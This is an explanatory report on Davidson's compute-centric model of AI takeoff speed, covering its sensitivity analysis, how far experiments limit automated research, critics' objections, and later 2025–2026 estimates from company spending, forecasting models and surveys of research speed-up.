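| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Algorithm quality | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A year before full automation, algorithms double in quality about every ten weeks. Davidson calculated each median separately, so a row does not describe any single run. He thinks world output grows too fast in the model, because there is no delay before companies use new AI systems.

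Davidson adjusted the results by judgement to get his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under a year, mostly for a sudden jump in AI capabilities that the model cannot represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general to allow for delays in using AI, moving workers and gathering data. His median stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose to 20 years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives his odds for a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP as about 40% for a takeoff under a year, 70% for under three years and 90% for under ten.

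### The seven most important settings

To find out which parameters matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative value to its aggressive value and kept the others fixed. He ranked them by their importance for takeoff speed:

1. The training compute required for AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty
4. Software returns
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the general economy
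6. How strongly the cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. How far extra thinking time for AI can reduce the training needed for full automation

A parameter's rank depends partly on how uncertain Davidson was about it. The training requirement can vary by many orders of magnitude, while software returns vary only from 0.8 to 5. A parameter with a strong effect would rank low if he gave it a narrow range. The summary ranks the parameters but doesn't include how many years each one adds or removes.

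The seven parameters do not include substitution between experiments and cognitive work. The sixth is similar, but it concerns how well work on one cognitive task replaces work on another. Davidson does not explain why the experiment parameters are missing, and neither his summary nor Epoch AI's instructions for the code give takeoff times for different values of these parameters.

The experiment parameters may be missing from Davidson's ranking because he and Epoch added experiments to the model late. An outside reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* agreed that it could be important to model the role of computational experiments in software research, so the version under review probably did not include them. If Davidson used a similar version for his ranking, he could not have ranked these parameters.

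The equation for research input suggests they might have ranked low anyway. The table shows how much research input rises, assuming an illustrative weight of 0.3 on experiments and no parallelisation penalty.

| Increase in cognitive input | Increase in experiment compute | rho_E = 0 | rho_E = −0.5 | rho_E = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 10 times | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 30 times | none | 11 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
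| 1,000 times | 10 times | 251 | 73 | 33 |

The first row roughly represents a five-year takeoff, in which AI has automated most of the research tasks and the stock of chips has grown about tenfold. Changing rho_E from zero to −1 then lowers research input by only 13%. The effect on takeoff time would be smaller still, because software is only one of the three factors that enlarge the biggest training run. The difference becomes large when cognitive input grows much faster than the number of chips, as in the last row. In the model this happens mostly around and after full automation, when the period measured by takeoff time has ended. A low rank for the experiment parameters would therefore be weak evidence about how they affect progress from AGI to superintelligence.

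### Testing the experiment settings

Readers can check this explanation in the playground, starting from the best-guess preset. They may want to record the date of full automation as well as the takeoff time, because the defaults may not match Davidson's summary. By late 2023, users were getting full automation in 2040 at the best-guess settings, while the summary gives 2044. Davidson says that allowing extra thinking time to replace some training brings AGI forward by about five years, so the playground may have had that option switched on. The option should stay either on or off throughout the test.

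The test needs four sets of baseline settings:

| Baseline | Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Software returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1e36 | 1e4 | 1.25 |
| Higher returns | 1e36 | 1e4 | 2.5 |
| Easier AGI | 3e29 | 1e2 | 1.25 |
| Easier AGI and higher returns | 3e29 | 1e2 | 2.5 |

One test is to change only the substitution parameter between experiments and cognitive work at each baseline, for example to −0.1, −0.5 and −1, then restore it and change only the weight on experiments. If takeoff time barely changes at the best guess but changes by a year or more at another baseline, the original ranking leaves out an interaction between settings. It would also help to check the curve for algorithm quality after full automation. In Davidson's best-guess run, this curve becomes almost vertical as AGI approaches, and a strong limit from experiments should flatten it even if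 takeoff time stays the same.

One command in Epoch AI's code runs a similar test. It runs the model with a chosen parameter at its conservative, best-guess and aggressive values, keeping the other parameters at their best guesses. The inputs are in a spreadsheet that anyone can copy. To test whether the experiment parameter matters more when software returns are high, a reader can change the best guess for returns to 2.5 and run the command again.

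The training requirement is worth varying in this test because it affects how much the choice of rho_E matters. At a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, Davidson's assumptions give ten trillion AGIs when the first one is trained. At 3e29 FLOP, they give only about three million, if the compute to run one AGI stays the same. Compared with 30,000 human researchers, ten trillion AGIs are an increase of about 300 million times, and three million are an increase of 100 times. With experiment compute fixed, a 100-fold increase in cognitive input raises research input 25 times at rho_E = 0 and 7 times at rho_E = −0.5. A 300-million-fold increase raises it about 900,000 times and 11 times, respectively. So if AGI is easy to train, the choice of rho_E should matter much less at first, and matter more as better algorithms multiply the AI workforce.

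### Kokotajlo's settings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, published his own settings soon after its release. He had written a story in 2021 about how AI might develop over the following five years, and he wanted to see whether the model could reproduce it. He made three changes to the best guess, of which he called the last two optional:

- The training requirement falls from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP.
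- Software returns rise from 1.25 to 2.5, which undoes Davidson's halving of the historical estimate. Kokotajlo thought the higher figure fitted the evidence better.
- The gap shrinks from 1e4 to 1e2, because AGI that is easier to train leaves less room for a wide gap.

With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the simulation reaches a singularity in mid-2028. Kokotajlo provisionally adopted these figures as part of his story because they were close enough to what he had expected when he wrote it.

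With these changes, AGI requires 3e29 FLOP, which is five orders of magnitude more than the largest training run of 2022. At the best guess, the gap is 11.5 orders. The 20% mark moves to 3e27 FLOP, three orders above that run, so developers could cover much of the distance by using more of the world's existing chips.

Kokotajlo did not change any experiment settings, so his fast result does not depend on an unusual view of how well thinking replaces experiments. But his higher returns weaken the limit that experiments place on progress. With returns of 2.5, software progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips even if experiments have a moderate weight. Because his result combines all three changes, it does not show how much of the speed comes from the higher returns.

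### What one change at a time can miss

The outside reviewer's main objection to the sensitivity analysis was that a parameter's effect may depend on the values of the others. If so, varying one parameter while holding the rest at their best guesses would be misleading. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and doing the same for every pair of parameters. Another suggestion was to calculate the correlation between takeoff time and each parameter across the existing Monte Carlo runs. This would take little extra work, but the results would be harder to interpret because Davidson deliberately correlated some of the inputs.

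The reviewer also questioned the way the FTM multiplies hardware by software. In a comparison of transformers with an older type of language model, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending that pattern from 1e24 FLOP to 1e36 would make the advantage about 150 times larger, and three such advances would add a factor of several million that the FTM leaves out. This would make large training runs more productive than in the FTM and small experiments less informative. However, the reviewer thought that researchers can often predict how a new design will scale from tests several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training run, and that these tests might not need to grow over time.

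The reviewer thought Davidson had averaged several estimates of the gap that were actually lower limits. If so, he should have used the largest one, which points to a wider gap and a slower takeoff. The reviewer still expected a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because a new technique, such as having models reason step by step, could produce a jump that no smooth measure of algorithm quality would capture.

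### A faster takeoff can mean later AGI

A narrower gap shortens takeoff, but in the FTM it also delays AGI. Suppose AGI needs 1e36 FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 and starts to help with research well before that. With a gap of one order of magnitude, AI can't do 20% of tasks until 1e35. People have to cover most of the extra three orders without much help from AI, which takes at least six years at the average speed Davidson expects from human investment, and the last order then passes quickly.

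One critic traced part of this result to the code, where the gap between 20% and 100% automation also determines the spacing of the lower levels. If the requirement for AGI rises from 1e36 to 1e39 while the 20% mark stays at 1e32, the 5% mark falls from about 4e30 to 3e29. Investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner, although the only change in assumptions is that the hardest tasks are harder. When the critic edited the code to keep the lower levels fixed, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

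Davidson replied that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. That is a reasonable default without other information about the tasks, but it would be wrong if, for example, language models could do many ordinary jobs while the remaining ones required a different kind of training that takes much more compute.

In another of the critic's examples, a new technique takes AI from 20% to 100% with almost no additional compute. Takeoff then lasts a little over nine months in Davidson's version and about a month longer in the edited one. The date of AGI differs more between the two versions, coming just over a year earlier than the best guess in Davidson's and 3.4 years earlier in the edited one.

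The critic also objected to treating the link between a slow takeoff and early AGI as a general rule, because whatever slows takeoff may change other parameters too. In one example, the critic widened the gap to 1e7, made research tasks harder to substitute for one another (lowering rho_T from −0.5 to −1.25), and removed the tradeoff between training and thinking time. With the same training requirement, takeoff was slower and AGI arrived later.

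### Kannegieter's case for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, gives five reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson does. They concern the date of full automation more than the length of takeoff. A delay lengthens takeoff only if it occurs after AI reaches the 20% mark.

The FTM does not include data, and Kannegieter thinks good data may become scarcer as AI-generated text fills the internet and copyright holders go to court. Davidson broadly agreed about the direction but replied that synthetic data might eventually be better than random internet text. Kannegieter answered that synthetic data would have to reflect the real world accurately, both in individual examples and in their overall distribution.

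His second reason is that AI systems lacked common sense and could not form abstractions, and he doubted that more compute could fix this. Davidson thought these abilities might come with scale.

Kannegieter also expects automation to raise world output by less than the model predicts, because companies may replace people with cheaper but slightly worse AI, and displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs. Davidson replied that AI investment can grow even if output does not, as long as it takes a larger share of output. In the FTM, ordinary economic growth accounts for little of the growth in chip spending, so this objection has a limited effect until AI speeds up the economy considerably.

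A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could do more damage. Kannegieter estimates that losing the island's factories would set back production of the most advanced chips by about 20 months. If this setback came during takeoff and stopped all progress for that long, it would lengthen the median takeoff of 2.9 years by more than half. Researchers could still improve algorithms using existing chips, so the delay might be shorter.

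Finally, he argues for a harsher parallelisation penalty. He cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.2 for the exponent, compared with the playground's default of 0.7, and says that inexperienced investors, competing companies and rival countries will duplicate a lot of work. Davidson pointed out that new talent entering the field would offset some of this. Changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 at the best-guess settings. In the discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a commenter reports that the same change delays it by two years at the aggressive settings and by three at the commenter's own.

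Another comment under Kannegieter's review quotes the model's description of the penalty, which is an exponent. The simulation raises the output of each research production function to this exponent before adding it to the running total, so the penalty applies to experiments and thinking combined.

A five-year delay is surprisingly short for such a large change. If software returns stayed at 1.25, human research would produce long-run progress of about 3% a year at an exponent of 0.1, compared with 22% at 0.7. The playground may therefore raise the returns when the penalty becomes harsher, so that the model still fits past progress. In that case, the delay would mainly reflect how much less a sudden increase in research by AI speeds up progress in the model.

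## What measurements and later models say about the experiment assumption

In 2023 Davidson had no data on how well thinking replaces experiments in software research. Since then, economists have estimated this from AI companies' spending, forecasters have built it into new simulations, and a few companies have disclosed how they use their chips. Each source could tighten or loosen the FTM's limit on automated research. The baseline for comparison here is the earlier examples, which used a weight of 0.3 on experiments and a rho_E of −0.5. With those values, unlimited thinking speeds up research about 11-fold.

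### A number from factories

Epoch AI's researchers used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a rho of about −0.4. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research. They argue that an elasticity as low as 0.7 would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

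Taken alone, the factory figure loosens the limit slightly, raising the ceiling from 11 to about 17. Epoch's conclusion sounds much stronger, and Davidson writes that he isn't sure how Epoch reached it. Epoch may have used the condition for accelerating progress. If software returns are 2.5 and AI does all the cognitive tasks on a fixed stock of chips, equal weights for thinking and experiments mean that progress stops speeding up once algorithms are 2.6 times as good as at the start. If experiments have a weight of 0.3, progress stops speeding up once algorithms are 19 times as good. With returns of 1.25, progress slows from the beginning in both cases. Epoch's claim therefore depends on the weight and the returns as much as on the factory data.

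### Davidson's case for a weaker limit

In his 2025 article for Forethought, Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research than in factories. Economists' estimates of rho for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, so the estimates could be wrong in either direction, but his other arguments all support a weaker limit.

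Estimates of rho tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers is short of equipment at first, but people later invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, so that rho would soon look close to zero. It may take longer, because researchers would have to find out which new methods work, and that may itself require experiments.

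Factory data also describe adding workers of the same quality, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. In the FTM's equation, with experiment compute fixed and rho_E at −0.5, a sixfold gain requires a 42-fold increase in cognitive input. This suggests that either talent is worth a great deal of ordinary labour or the limit is weaker than −0.5 implies, though eight guesses are weak evidence for either.

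Davidson also answers the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past ten years. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. The number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden part of the effect of having fewer experiments.

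His last argument is that developers can choose the routes to better AI that need the fewest experiments, such as extrapolating from small tests or improving the software that surrounds a model. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some routes offer only limited gains. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. And if training consists of two equally costly processes and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half.

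Davidson's own estimate comes from asking how fast software could possibly improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work on today's chips. He finds a maximum below 10 times the current pace implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, that puts rho between −0.2 and 0, but the conversion depends on the weight:

| Fastest possible progress | rho with equal weights | rho with a weight of 0.3 on experiments |
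|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −0.30 | −0.52 |
| 30 times | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| 100 times | −0.15 | −0.26 |

A rho_E of −0.5 is at the edge of what Davidson considers implausible, and his 2025 position loosens the limit. That position is still a judgement, as was his 2023 guess of a hundredfold ceiling for hardware research.

Davidson writes that, within his range, the choice of rho makes little difference early on, while cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This is true at the lower end. With equal weights, 10 times the cognitive labour raises research input 2.8 times if rho is −0.2 and 3.2 times if rho is zero. At 1,000 times the cognitive labour, the gap is large, with research input rising 10 times and 32 times respectively. Davidson put the chance that effective training compute grows by five orders of magnitude within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

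### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method infers the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use ten times as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 1, about 380 times as much if it is 2.58, and the same amount if it is zero. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor, which gave an elasticity of 2.58, or a rho of 0.61. Thinking and compute would then be good substitutes,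 and research would have no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms do not increase this number, because they raise the effective amount of both kinds of compute by the same factor. Training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a rising share of their money on these experiments. Under this specification, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra thinking alone would bring no gain.

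The two results mostly survive changes to the data:

| Data and method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

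Whitfill and Wu call the variants in their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but one elasticity, 0.89, is below one rather than above it. It corresponds to a rho of −0.12, which implies a ceiling, though with a weight of 0.3 the ceiling would be about 23,000 times the current pace. The second column is less precise than it looks, because the standard error of the main estimate is 0.42 once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data. Even the factory elasticity of 0.7 is within two standard errors of that estimate.

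The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The second estimate then depends on how headcount moved with wages and prices, because research compute no longer varies independently of training compute.

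The assumption also fits poorly with the result that researchers and near-frontier experiments are needed in fixed proportions, because a company with a constant number of experiments would then have no reason to keep hiring. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic increased their headcount two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The companies may have learned to extrapolate from smaller experiments, which would mean that the number of useful experiments grew.

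If raw compute were the right input, as the first specification assumes, adding training compute to the regression should not change the elasticity, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first specification, but it does not show that the second is correct. Together, the estimates are compatible both with no limit and with a far tighter limit than the one in the FTM, so they give little reason to change the 2023 settings in either direction.

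### What growth in both inputs hides

Whitfill and Wu used prices because staff and compute have grown at similar rates, so the record of algorithmic progress provides very little information about rho. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of two- to threefold yearly growth in staff at the leading companies and 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI chips. If staff triple every year, experiment compute grows 3.3-fold, and experiments have a weight of 0.3, research input after three years depends very little on rho_E. It reaches 29.7 times its starting level with perfect substitutes, 29.4 times at a rho_E of zero and 29.2 times at −1. Measurements of research output are not precise enough to distinguish these cases.

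Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the earlier estimates as inconclusive and suggest experiments inside AI companies. The best would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. As in the earlier example of doubling, the answer for twice the researchers would say little about rho_E. Twice the compute is no more informative, but a tenfold cut is:

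| Change, with cognitive input fixed | rho_E = 0 | rho_E = −0.5 | rho_E = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the experiment compute | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| One-tenth of the experiment compute | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The tenfold cut separates the values because it creates the same kind of imbalance as automation does.

### The AI Futures model and the tenfold cut

The inputs to the December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, include how much research would slow if experiment compute fell to a tenth and how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour. Both are necessary because the slowdown alone doesn't determine the weight on compute and rho_E. For example, a slowdown to 0.37 of the original pace fits a weight of 0.3 and a rho_E of −0.5, which would cap research at 11 times the original pace. It fits a weight of 0.43 and a rho_E of zero equally well,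 with no cap.

The model's median rho is about −0.155, within Davidson's 2025 range. The forecasters' 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the current pace. With a weight of 0.3 in the FTM's equation, those limits correspond to a rho_E of −1.7 and −0.23. The 2023 values are well within this range, which is based more on informed guesses than on data.

The AI Futures model differs from the FTM more in its structure than in its numbers. It gives coding labour and experiment compute separate diminishing returns, with exponents of 0.5 and 0.65, whereas the FTM applies a single parallelisation penalty to the combined total. It also separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Taste multiplies the combined output of coding and experiments, so it isn't subject to the ceiling.

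Suppose cognitive input has already grown a thousandfold with a fixed stock of chips, and researchers then become 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments, which is the AI Futures model's gap between a median researcher and one in the top thousandth. In that model, research effort rises by a factor of 3.7. If the FTM counted the same improvement as 3.7 times as much cognitive input, research input would rise from 9.6 to 10.3 at a rho_E of −0.5.

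Better taste could therefore keep research accelerating on a fixed number of experiments. This happens in 38% of simulations run with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The slowdown from the tenfold cut is still one of several inputs that, at pessimistic values, stretch the time from automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

Evidence on AI's research taste is limited. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Taste may also depend on experiments, since researchers acquire much of it by seeing which ideas work. If taste goes out of date as the field moves on, keeping it outside the ceiling understates the limit.

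Some newer models do not address when a shortage of experiments could prevent an acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves this question out and examines when AI's thinking can replace human thinking.

### Simulating experiments one at a time

The simulation in *Pseudocode for the model* includes waiting, which neither the FTM nor the AI Futures equation does. Ten research teams choose from a pool of possible experiments. A team with better taste looks at more candidates and picks the one with the largest expected gain for the work it requires. A team can prepare another experiment while one runs, but can have no more than three under way.

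AI speeds up every stage of an experiment except the run itself, which only better monitoring can shorten, for instance by helping a team notice early that a run has failed.

This limits the increase in output even without a CES function. In the earlier example, an experiment takes two weeks of work and two weeks of running time. A human team finishes one every two weeks, because it can work on the next while the last one runs. If the work becomes instantaneous, the team can keep three running constantly and finish three every two weeks, so its output can only triple. If the run takes one day instead of two weeks, output can rise 42-fold. In general, the greatest possible increase is three times the ratio of working time to running time, before allowing for better monitoring or taste.

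Long-running experiments could therefore hold back research much more than the FTM's equation implies, and quick ones much less. But the cap of three experiments per team is a simplification, and a note in the document says it should probably rise over time. With more chips or smaller experiments, a team could run dozens at once. The simulation does not establish how much running time limits research, because its constants were chosen to make a typical run without automation look reasonable.

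### How companies divide their compute

Direct figures on companies' use of chips are scarce, but they agree on one point. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on research and development with the estimated cost of training the models that three companies released:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
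|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% includes experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, not of operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as training runs do, a 90% share of the spending would be about 82% of the operations.

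These shares can be used to check the weight in the FTM's equation, because a cost-minimising company's spending shares equal the weights. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its R&D compute budget on something other than final training runs. If half of that went to experiments, a weight of 0.3 would imply that the company spent $5.25 billion on researchers in the same year, more than its whole R&D compute budget. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

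If salaries were a third of the total and experiments the rest, the weight on experiments would be 0.67. The ceiling at a rho_E of −0.5 would then fall from 11 to 2.3, and progress on fixed chips could accelerate only with software returns above 3. The true weight is probably lower, because the rest of the cost includes the final training run and other uses of chips. The spending data are still the clearest evidence for a tighter limit than the illustrative settings give, because they imply a higher weight, which lowers the ceiling whatever the value of rho.

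The stock of experiment compute also appears to have grown substantially. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, 80% more than the year before, and each dollar probably bought more computation than it had previously.

In 2026 a new use of research compute began to compete with experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes on his blog a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending would total $150,000 over 250 working days.

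These chips do cognitive work in the FTM's sense, so a company's R&D compute is becoming a less reliable guide to its experiment compute. A company whose research was limited mainly by a lack of experiments would have little reason to give so much more of its compute to AI workers, so OpenAI apparently still found additional cognitive work worth the compute, at least up to the summer of 2026.

### Research speed-up from AI

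Most measurements of how much AI speeds up research are users' own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the evaluation organisation METR in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of about four times from Anthropic's staff. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. An experiment on tools from early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

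Cunningham and colleagues use these reports to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration requires that

returns to research × growth in research effort per point × points gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

where algorithmic progress is the natural logarithm of efficiency. They set the returns to 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. This is lower than the FTM's 1.25 and differs in kind, because their research inputs include experiment compute. The third factor is about 6.5, so one more point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

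The fourfold gain came with a 16-point rise, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. But the staff were reporting on their own work, and research also needs experiments. If experiment compute is fixed and has a weight of 0.3, quadrupling cognitive input multiplies research input by 2.4 at a rho_E of −0.5 and by 2.6 at zero, or about 6% per point in either case. With a weight of 0.67, the gain would be 2% to 3% per point.

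Whether this correction changes the answer depends on how fast algorithms were improving:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

All four growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. At the highest rate, the reported 9% would be enough for acceleration, but the 6% that remains after allowing for experiments would not. But both percentages are averages over 16 points of progress, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising.

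In a 2026 note for METR, two of the same researchers call the calibration very loose. They list experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Direct evidence would have to come from a company whose AI systems do most of the research, and no company had reported being close to that by the summer of 2026. Anthropic judged in its July system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.
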